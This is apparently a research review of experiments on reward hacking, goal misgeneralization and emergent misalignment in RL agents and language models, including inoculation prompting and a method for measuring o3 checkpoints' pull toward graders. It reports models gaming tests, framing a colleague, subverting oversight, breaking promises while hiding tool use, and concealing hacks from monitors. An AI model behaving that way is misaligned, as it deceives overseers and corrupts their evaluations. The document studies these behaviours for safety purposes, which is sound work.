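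Whether an agent learned a blend of the two goals depended on how much the cheese had moved in training. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, each with the cheese placed within a top-right block, ranging in size from 1×1 to 15×15. The networks trained with the two smallest blocks never went for cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region, while those trained with larger blocks did so at least sometimes. But agents kept using location as a guide until the block was quite large.

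### How many separating levels it takes to remove a goal

A *separating level*, such as a maze with the cheese far from the corner, is the equivalent of a conflict episode for two goals like these. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such levels are rare in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their terms, the true goal is the one that earns reward, and the proxy is the one that usually coincides with it.

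Their first theorem formalises the idea of slack. Suppose the most an agent can earn in any level is 1, and 1% of training levels are separating. An agent that pursues only the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels, or 0.01 on average. If training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, it can stop with this agent. The theorem shows that a proxy can survive whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. Whether it does survive also depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

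Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on three maze games in which pursuing a proxy goal usually also achieved the intended one. They varied the share of levels that separated the two goals from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the first game, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it usually lay on a dish, and touching only the dish ended the episode without reward. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random, produced agents that pursued the proxy until separating levels made up about 10% of the total in the first and third games, and about 1% in the dish game. These agents did well on ordinary levels but competently pursued the wrong goal in separating levels.

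These thresholds are specific to each game, so the 2% that worked so well in CoinRun can't be used to predict what another agent would need. In the dish game, the researchers deliberately made the proxy easy to notice by showing the dish in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese in only one. When they showed each in one layer, even ordinary training was fairly robust at very small shares.

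Longer training helped a little. When 0.1% of levels in the dish game were separating, continuing ordinary training past the usual 200 million steps gradually removed the proxy. At smaller shares, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the alternative methods achieved in 200 million. The proxy might still have disappeared with more training, because the replicator equation implies that separating levels a tenth as common would need ten times as long, or more than 2,000 million steps.

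### Choosing levels by regret

The alternative methods choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. Suppose the best possible score in a maze is 0.9. If the cheese is in the usual corner, an agent that always goes to the corner scores 0.9 and has no regret. If the cheese is elsewhere, it scores 0 and its regret is 0.9. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. As long as the agent tends to go to the corner, the adversary keeps finding mazes where doing so lowers its score.

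Choosing the levels with the lowest scores doesn't work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner game, the adversary mostly collected mazes in which walls made the cheese unreachable, and the agents learned very little. Regret is zero in such mazes, because no agent could have done better.

The second theorem covers an ideal version of this method, *minimax regret*, in which the adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest and training minimises that regret. If training gets within a small margin of the minimum, the agent's score is within that margin of the best possible score on any mix of levels, however rare separating levels were originally.

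Real versions fall short of this but often do much better than ordinary training. In the corner game, every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese when 1% of levels were separating, and some methods did so when the share was even lower. The strongest combination let the adversary make altered copies of useful levels and gave it the exact best possible score for each level. This combination was very robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was separating.

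Developers rarely know the best possible score, so the researchers also tested an estimate based on the highest score the agent had ever achieved on a level. This failed in Keys and Chests because agents seldom happened to get a high score in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much better they could have done. The method that copies levels then performed worse than ordinary training. Agents trained with several of the methods also had blind spots, places in a maze where they failed to go for the cheese.

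Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in levels that separate the two goals. This assumption matters for a model that cares about both the intended task and reward, because a faulty grader reverses their roles. Where a test is wrong, concern for correct code becomes the proxy, and training would remove it. The maze results suggest that this concern could survive if such errors are rare. They also suggest that choosing coding tasks by regret could be dangerous. An honest model has high regret wherever a hack would have scored better, so the adversary would select tasks that the grader marks wrongly and train the model on them.

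### Goals learned one after the other

In the most recent of these experiments, Brown and Young studied what happens to an agent's first goal when training moves on to a second. Their agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and most then trained on a different object. The researchers then gave each agent 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs of objects. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. The researchers fitted a single score for each object using three quarters of the pairs, and these scores predicted the favourite in about 90% of the remaining pairs that were not close to a tie.

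The first goal usually continued to influence what an agent valued after it learned the second. For example, an agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. In the simplest version of the experiment, the second set of mazes contained only the new object, so an interest in blue diamonds never reduced the agent's reward.

An existing goal could also block a new one. An agent that learned to seek a red diamond and then trained on a red cross came to value red even more. But it cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross, because its interest in red was already earning the reward. A strong task motive could block a reward motive in the same way.

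The order of training mattered less than these examples might suggest. A version of Brown and Young's model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full version, but a version that ignored the first stage of training did much worse. Each agent came from a single training run, but there were enough agents to show the general patterns.

### Why a wish for reward may behave differently

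The goals in all these experiments are places, objects, colours and shapes. None of the agents represents its grader. The CoinRun critic predicts reward from the picture on the screen but has no information about how the game assigns points. If the designers changed the rules so that the dish earned the reward, an agent whose goal was cheese would keep fetching it until training changed that goal. A language model whose goal was reward could read the new rules and go to the dish on its first attempt.

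This makes it risky to apply the thresholds from the maze games to reward seeking. A model that wants reward in general can benefit from every kind of grading mistake it recognises, so the relevant number is their combined frequency. A hundred kinds that each affect 0.1% of episodes could give reward seeking an advantage in 10% of episodes, which is roughly the share of separating levels that ordinary training needed in the corner game and in Keys and Chests.

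## Experiments that train language models further after reward seeking has begun

Since 2025, researchers have taught language models to hack their training tasks, and have either trained them further afterwards or changed the training while the models were still learning to hack. None of these experiments started from a model for which researchers had measured how strongly the task and reward each motivated it. Most researchers counted hacks and tested for other misbehaviour, so their results show more about where unwanted behaviour appears than about what motivates it.

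### A model that behaved well only in chat

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), from Anthropic, reports the most influential of these experiments. The researchers first told a model about ways to make coding tests pass without solving the problem, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks where those hacks worked, drawn from Anthropic's real training.

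The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways that no grader had rewarded. These included reasoning about harmful goals, cooperating with malicious actors and trying to subvert oversight (Jose and Stastny, 2026, *Shallow Beliefs*). Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more broadly.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts, rewarding answers that people prefer. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where the model carries out a task over many steps.

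The behavior differs by context rather than being evenly mixed across all of them. Averaging over all the tests would hide this difference, and more safety training on chat would have little left to correct.

A likely cause of the difference is that the safety training covered only chat. Under the transfer rule that Cheng and colleagues derived, training on one kind of prompt changes behaviour on another only as far as the two overlap. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) that safety training on more diverse prompts worked. Agentic tests may also offer more opportunities to misbehave, but this is a less likely cause and can't explain the whole difference, because the model had misbehaved in both kinds of test before the safety training.

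*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* cites this model as an example of a context-dependent motive, but it is less clear that the remaining motive was a desire for reward. Sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors don't raise a coding score. A model that had become generally hostile in agentic work would produce the same results.

Other researchers have struggled to get such strong effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). When the prompt described the hacks, all four models learned to use them under most settings. When only the invented documents described them, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

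The Olmo models that learned from documents had average misalignment scores between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a single test, in which the model could advance its own interests by framing a human colleague. One model framed the colleague 65% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. Misbehaviour varied greatly between situations even before safety training.

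Two incidental findings by Golechha and colleagues matter for tracking a blend of motives during training. In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero and the model then learned to hack again, more robustly than before. They don't know why, and it may be a fault in the training, but it shows that the rate of hacking need not rise steadily. They also found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model led some models to reason as if they were solving the problem honestly and then hack anyway. A researcher judging motives from the written reasoning would count these hacks as attempts to do the task. The evidence for the penalty's role comes from only a few runs.

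### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from being rewarded for a hack. Suppose developers are about to train a model on the date-counting function and suspect that some of the tests are wrong. They add a sentence to the training prompt saying that only passing the tests matters here and that special cases are fine. The model writes the special-case line and earns full reward, and training reinforces this behavior. But because the model was following instructions, training is less likely to teach it to disobey. After training, the developers remove the sentence and use the model with ordinary prompts.

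Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained the small model Qwen 2 7B on coding solutions that all worked only for the visible test. When the training prompts included an instruction to write this kind of code, the resulting model hacked less and solved more problems correctly than one trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad examples. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts doesn't by itself explain the benefit.

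The wording of an instruction strongly affects how well it works. An instruction usually works better if it already makes the untrained model misbehave. Wichers and colleagues could measure this relationship in four cases, and found correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But in an experiment on models that agree too readily with users, an instruction to behave as if the user was right became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond".

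Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, show most clearly how the method can separate two habits that a model would otherwise learn together. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals. When the prompts instead told it to use capitals, it wrote Spanish in ordinary letters after training.

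Another experiment trained a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. That model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. Adding the instruction about Spanish to the prompts in the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French. The training answers were identical in both cases, so the prompts alone determined whether the model mixed the two languages or consistently used one.

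Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. If the prompt already asks for Spanish, the model can predict the answer without becoming more inclined to speak Spanish in general, so training changes that inclination less. One of their tests used an instruction that implied the habit only if the model knew an invented fact. The instruction worked after they taught the model that fact, but not before.

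MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning and found that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has since begun using it to train its Claude models. The method mainly limited how far the bad behaviour spread. The inoculated models still learned to hack, so it didn't make them care only about the task. These results fit the two-weight model's prediction that a believable instruction stops the task weight from falling while the reward weight keeps rising, but the experiment didn't measure either weight.

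Attempts to reproduce this finding have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, and on two tests they saw the most misalignment with inoculation prompts. Jose and Stastny had clearer success with the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which they trained on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The runs that learned to hack also became more misaligned without inoculation, but with it they were about as misaligned as models that had never learned to hack.

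Jose and Stastny then tried to instil the same idea before reinforcement learning. They wrote about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws, and trained the model on them. The model then described hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. After reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. On one test, part of the difference had appeared before reinforcement learning began.

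Documents that linked hacking to a particular style of ethical reasoning did change what the model learned from hacking. Jose and Stastny therefore think documents can add a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad character. They tested one model in one environment, and a company could train on far more documents. But the model's stated approval of hacking did not predict how further training would change it, which is a reason not to judge a model's motives by asking what it approves of.

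The experiment also shows why an unwanted mixture may stop changing. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens those that scored above average. Once the model hacked every time, all its attempts earned the same reward, so training had almost nothing left to strengthen. The misalignment scores stayed flat for the rest of the run. Under these conditions, a model that still cared somewhat about the task could continue to do so indefinitely, because more training on the same problems would barely change its motives.

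### Misbehaviour that returns with the right cue

Dubiński and colleagues argue that several common remedies restrict misbehaviour to certain contexts rather than remove it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked it to format its answer as Python code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, even though the questions were unrelated to programming.

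In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then retrained on 10,000 helpful chat answers, as a developer would do on discovering a problem. Misaligned answers became very rare without the coding cue and fell to 0.41% with it. This was still ten times the rate without the cue, but the later training had removed most of the problem. The evidence for hidden misbehaviour is much stronger when good and bad examples are mixed from the start.

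Inoculation prompts can become cues for the behavior they are meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues used training data that, without inoculation, made GPT-4.1 identify as Adolf Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in a particular format. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs when they tested the model without the inoculation prompt, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when they included it. In some runs, even prompts that told the model never to adopt an unexpected character brought the persona back. A differently worded inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to that one brought it back.

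This is a serious concern for developers who use inoculation, but the experiments probably overstate the problem in reinforcement learning, because most of them trained models to imitate answers written by other models. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers to the original instruction 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. For DeepSeek V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in an experiment without reasoning and 3.1% when the training answers included it. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their models on their own attempts, with reasoning throughout, so their training had both advantages. When they instead rewrote the prompts of finished attempts and trained a model to imitate the results, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tests.

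When a model is motivated partly by the intended task and partly by reward, a low rate of hacking after retraining is weak evidence about the reward motive unless the tests resemble the original training. A developer who knows that a model learned to hack in coding environments should test it in similar environments, using prompts with the same instructions and formatting.

### Learning to hack from correct answers

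The experiments described so far all rewarded bad behaviour or included it in the training data. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested whether a model could learn reward hacking from examples that all ended in correct work.

Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and the model hacked in 28% of its attempts. They kept only the honest solutions, which they checked with another language model and by hand, and this left 146 examples. Then they removed the encouragement to hack from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, including the reasoning that came before each solution.

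The model hacked more often afterwards on new problems of the same kind. When Azarbal and colleagues trained it on the same honest solutions but kept the original prompt, it hacked less often.

The reasoning in the training examples is the most likely cause of the hacking. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect test before deciding to write the correct logic first. After training on this text, the model had such thoughts more often when given an ordinary prompt, and on new problems they sometimes ended in a hack. The model could also have picked up subtler patterns from its own writing, but the effect carried over to other models, which suggests that the content of the reasoning mattered.

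Among other models, the same examples made GPT-4o hack more often, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked frequently before, hack less often. In every case, the models still hacked more than those trained with the original prompt. One reader suggested that the examples have opposing effects because they teach a model both to think about hacking and to end with honest work. In this explanation, the first effect matters more for a model that rarely hacks, and the second for a model that already thinks about hacking all the time.

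This bears on whether a blend stays stable in agreement episodes. If two ways of reasoning earn the same reward, the replicator equation predicts no change in how often the model uses each. But Azarbal and colleagues changed the proportions by choosing training examples that contained more thoughts about tests than the model would normally have. The shift happened even though the final answers were correct, because the training also taught the model the reasoning that led to them.

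Reinforcement learning doesn't normally switch prompts in this way, and Azarbal and colleagues say that their mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack. The result also comes from a single kind of coding task. A natural check, which several readers requested, would be to train on the solutions without the reasoning. If hacking still increased, something other than the explicit thoughts about tests would have to explain it.

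A remedy called *recontextualisation* reverses this idea. Developers have the model answer a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train it on those answers as though the prompt had permitted misbehaviour. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this teaches the model to resist misbehaving even when its instructions allow it.

To apply recontextualisation to the date-counting function, developers would ask the model for honest code that follows the real calendar. They would then replace that request with one that allows special cases, and train the model on the honest code it wrote. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' main version of inoculation, the model sees the permissive prompt both when it writes the code and when it learns from it. Recontextualisation therefore gives the model better examples to learn from, as long as it behaves well when asked. It would be less useful for a model whose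 reward motive was strong enough to make it hack despite the request.

### When the model knows what the grader wants

Safety training works partly by rewarding good behaviour, so a model motivated by reward can do well in it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models not to work covertly against the people they serve. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They regard this as preliminary evidence that such training can teach a model what graders reward in particular settings without changing its motivations.

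The two-weight model is one way to understand this. Suppose a grader correctly rewards honesty, so honest behaviour is best for both the task and reward. If a language model doesn't think about the grader, only its concern for honesty can lead it to behave honestly, so training strengthens that concern. If a second language model knows what the grader rewards, its interest in reward also leads it to behave honestly, so training strengthens both motives. The second would be less honest than the first wherever it expected no grader, or a grader that rewarded something else.

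*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) notes that further reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities only slightly weakened the effects of the same training. An improvement can therefore last through later training and still be narrow. Developers who retest a model only in familiar settings might conclude that its motives had changed when it had only learned what those settings reward.

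### Hacking without a broader change of character

Yudelson and Ivanov found that the effects of hacking spread much less than MacDiarmid and colleagues had found. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on varied coding environments that the models could exploit, without explaining how in the prompts or in any documents. The models discovered many kinds of hack, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it started.

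After training, both models hacked more often in unfamiliar environments, including a chess game, but with uneven success. They often tried the first exploit they found and gave up if it failed. In one maze task, a model could easily get a high score by reading the scoring function in the task's files, but the models seldom read it. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a collection of hacking strategies and a mild tendency to use them. This resembles a kludge more than a general desire for reward.

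Both models showed almost no other misbehaviour. They scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues' study, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test, both before and after training. In the discussion of the post, a researcher quoted a similar finding from OpenAI, whose researchers saw no sign of a misaligned persona in a model that reasoned about its graders.

Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to worsen the model's behavior by adding a prompt partway through training that condemned reward hacking in the strongest terms, so that the model would have to disobey it to earn reward. Its hacking rate and reward dropped at first, then recovered within about 50 steps. The model showed no broader misalignment and never mentioned the prompt in its reasoning.

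The temporary drop shows that the instruction still affected a model that had already learned to hack. Continued reward then removed the effect in the training environments. In the two-weight model, this would happen if a remaining task motive briefly outweighed reward in some episodes, until training on those conflicts made reward the stronger motive. A kludge could produce the same pattern if the model learned to ignore one particular kind of prompt.

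None of the possible explanations for the difference from Anthropic's results is fully convincing. The models don't seem to be immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour. Documents about hacking might lead a model to see different exploits as a single trait that goes with a bad character, but MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misalignment when they described the hacks only in the prompt. Varied hacks might encourage separate strategies rather than the single identity as a cheater that a few simple hacks might encourage. But *Physics of RL* would suggest the opposite, that more varied training favours a general habit of thinking about reward.

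The training may also have been too short or too poorly tuned to produce a general motive, which Yudelson and Ivanov say they can't rule out. Their conclusion about narrow strategies is also in tension with a measurement by Højmark and colleagues, who found that a GPT-OSS 120B model trained to hack was more than twice as sensitive as the original model to beliefs about the grader. Training could have increased the model's interest in reward without making it persistent enough to search an unfamiliar environment for exploits.

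One reader said that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning had failed. If so, the published experiments make the effect look more common than it is. Another reader asked whether the models would misbehave if the tests used the same prompts as their training, as Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest they would.

### Rewarding good character and bad behaviour together

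Khursheed and colleagues came closest to training a model with known competing motives. They first used invented documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach GPT-OSS 20B to follow a short constitution. The constitution required the model to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. It also required the model to prefer certain cheeses and favour America, two preferences that made it easy to check whether the training had worked. They then rewarded the model for breaking one of the rules.

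In one experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised them for answering the plain versions. The original model's rate of harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with the constitution reached 60% in that time and had caught up with the original model by 120 steps. When the researchers also rewarded models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

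The constitution therefore delayed the change but didn't prevent it. A motive to avoid harm may have contributed little even to the delay, because a model trained without that rule changed just as slowly. Motives that developers reward in one set of episodes evidently give limited protection in another set where a different grader rewards the opposite.

In the second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained the models in hackable coding environments from Yudelson and Ivanov's collection. The original model's hacking rate on one set of new coding tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to hack, and continuing to reward them for following it made no difference. But they hacked less than the original model on short written tasks that stated how they would be graded.

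On one set of realistic software tasks, the models with the constitution had hacked about as often as the original model even before this training. Their commitment not to game evaluations may therefore never have extended to agentic coding. If so, reinforcement learning had little of that commitment to remove there, and the difference between coding and other tasks mostly existed before this training.

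The constitution did change how the models reasoned before giving harmful answers. When they answered the rewritten requests harmfully, they first argued 92% of the time that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this only 34% of the time after the same training. The models might have kept some concern for the rules while learning to interpret them more narrowly, which would be partly a change in belief. They might equally have learned to produce excuses. Reminding them of the constitution didn't bring their harmful answers close to the original rate, which counts against the idea that they had merely stopped keeping the rules in mind.

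Khursheed and colleagues cite a similar result from Colognese and Ward (2026), who gave models different attitudes to cheating before rewarding them for hacks. When models with an anti-cheating character learned to hack, they showed more of this self-justifying reasoning and left more of their hacks unmentioned in it. In Khursheed and colleagues' own coding experiment, automated monitors also caught a smaller share of hacks by the models with the constitution. A strong initial concern for the task could make a later reward motive harder to detect if the model learns to describe its hacks in terms of the rules it is breaking.

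## An experiment that sets the grader's wishes against the developer's

A model can hack out of habit or because it wants reward, so counting its hacks can't show how much it wants reward. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published a method that changes what a model believes about its grader and measures how far its behaviour shifts to match. They applied it to four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive points in training) from the reinforcement learning run that built up the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. Their study is the most direct evidence so far on how the influence of reward changes during a production training run.

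### Why a preference stated in the prompt is not enough

These checkpoints are easy to catch pursuing reward. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint returned 4. In tests designed to provoke this behaviour, the earliest and latest checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In tests where they could run commands, they looked for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of transcripts.

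Comparing the checkpoints is much harder. Højmark and colleagues tried to do it using only prompts. They gave the models short Python exercises with a note that the grader rewards one coding style while users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer the opposite. They swapped the preferences and measured how much the code changed. When the prompt also ordered a model to please one authority at all costs, its code followed that authority, so the test can detect a strong preference.

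Without such an order, the results were inconsistent. The models often ignored the note unless another instruction told them to think about it. When the note was in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint followed the grader more than the late one. When the note was in the user's message, the late checkpoint followed the grader more if users disagreed with it, and the two checkpoints followed it about equally if leadership disagreed. GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users and leadership by 40 and 19 percentage points respectively, but when the researchers added one line with a made-up task name, it favoured them over the grader by 5 and 9 points.

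A capable model that reads about a conflict between named authorities may suspect a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. In one transcript, the late checkpoint reasoned that "maybe we should purposely align with OpenAI leadership even if it reduces grade", and then wrote its code in leadership's style. Such clear cases were rare among the o3 checkpoints. More often, the model speculated at length about the test, and its reasoning didn't show why it chose as it did. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to the note whatever its motives.

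Højmark and colleagues criticize the prompt test for not showing that reward seeking rises over training. This objection is weak on its own, because they were trying to find out whether reward seeking rises. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better reason to distrust the test.

### Teaching the belief with invented documents

Their alternative uses synthetic document finetuning. The researchers describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. A language model extracts the facts of that world and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers. One is the script of a code-review video in which an engineer explains that graders treat comprehensions as a sign of expertise. The researchers then train the model under study to predict the text of these documents. The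 prompt for the later coding test doesn't mention any conflict, so it gives the model no sign of a trap.

The documents describe only what each authority wants. If they also described AI models complying, the model might just imitate those models, in which case its behaviour would reveal nothing about its motives.

Højmark and colleagues chose three coding style choices with no right answer. A programmer can build a list with a comprehension or an explicit loop, put text in single or double quotes, and handle errors by catching them or by letting the program fail immediately. They used four authorities: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The law was a control, because they expected a coding model to largely ignore it.

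Teaching the model about one authority was not enough. In early trials, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law required comprehensions. It inferred that leadership must want code that complied with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Højmark and colleagues call this kind of inference *belief transfer*. The model's style changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test couldn't identify which one the model was trying to please. Belief transfer would also affect a model with no interest in reward, which might reasonably guess that users like whatever the grader rewards.

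The solution is to teach two opposed preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants comprehensions and the developer wants loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. For a feature f, such as comprehensions,

gap = logit R(grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, developer wants f)

Here R is the share of a copy's solutions that have the feature, and the logit is the log-odds of that share. If the first copy wrote comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 1.39 − (−0.85) = 2.2, which would mean the copies leaned towards the grader's preferences. A gap of zero means swapping the preferences made no difference, and a negative gap means the copies leaned towards the developer's preferences. The researchers slightly adjust shares of 0% and 100%, which would otherwise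 make the gap infinite. They call the procedure *contrastive synthetic document finetuning*.

### Checking the method on models with known motives

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap identifies the right authority by training three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. They told the model to serve one authority in workspaces where the three disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own aim, and trained it on the result. In new conflicts of the same kind, each version served its authority 67% to 72% of the time.

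In all four coding evaluations, the versions trained to please the grader and leadership each favoured the authority they were trained to please. For example, on short Python tasks, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the grader-pleasing version's rate of writing comprehensions by 81 percentage points.

The results for the user-pleasing version were less clear. It favoured users on the short tasks but slightly favoured the grader on the other three evaluations. The researchers attribute this to the particular model used, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. Still, it had shifted towards users on all four evaluations compared with the original.

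This explanation is plausible. If it is right, the user-pleasing version is the closest the study comes to deliberately blending motives, because training added a new motive to an older one. The sign of the gap shows which motive is stronger, but someone who saw only a slightly negative gap could not tell that training had given the model a real interest in pleasing users.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack on coding tasks. They averaged the change in how often each model wrote comprehensions on short Python tasks, across the grader's contests with the other three authorities:

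| Model | Original | After training to hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research separately had the impression that training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The models trained to hack had learned to edit test files, which the invented documents never mention. Learning only to edit tests wouldn't make a model write comprehensions for a grader that prefers them, so training to hack seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general. The increase appeared in most of the other evaluations too. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on one task, where it almost never wrote code that catches errors, so the estimates were very imprecise.

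### The grader's pull over the o3 run

The four o3 checkpoints had capabilities-focused training but no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Ten put a small programming task inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable an oversight monitor, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

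Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities shifted in the grader's favour from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed much less, and Højmark and colleagues describe them as near zero. If training had simply made o3 more willing to act on anything it had read, these gaps should have grown too.

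The rise was very uneven. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader's gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Evaluation | Against users | Against leadership | Against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Coding after a promise | over 99% | 99% | over 99% |
| Coding with a moral dilemma | 17% | 89% | over 99% |
| Agentic coding exercises | 66% | 81% | 60% |
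| Average of all 14 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The agentic exercises come from a standard programming benchmark and are among the most ordinary tasks in the set, yet they give the weakest evidence of a rise. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. Such tasks may provoke less reward seeking, or the models may be less likely to recall the documents during them. In the ten added evaluations, 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader gave a probability above 95%.

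These probabilities account for the limited number of solutions from each copy, but not for chance differences between rounds of document training. The researchers trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates differed by only 4 points, though the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. Noise of that size probably couldn't produce the average rise, but it makes the weaker results for single evaluations less certain.

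The average also depends on the choice of evaluations. The researchers added the ten dilemmas because they expected ambiguous situations to make a model think more about grading. Since reward seeking can vary with the kind of input, the rise measured on this mix of tasks might be much smaller on routine programming tasks.

### Keeping a promise when the grader wants the task done

Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty in place of quotation marks, because quotation marks matter little. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model needs a supervisor's permission to complete a coding task. To get permission, it must promise never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool.

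| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader wants completion | Breaks promise if grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. After reasoning that the unit tests would fail if it stopped there, it made the promise and used the tool anyway, without telling the user.

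The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader wanted completion as it had before seeing any documents. Its behaviour changed most when it believed instead that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it had also learned that leadership wanted the task finished. This model would have looked very honest in a safety test that happened to convince it that honesty was being scored.

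The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often with either belief than it did before. The researchers suspect that exposure to so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of which authority wanted honesty. Comparing the two copies with each other removes most of this effect, but comparing either one with the original model would not.

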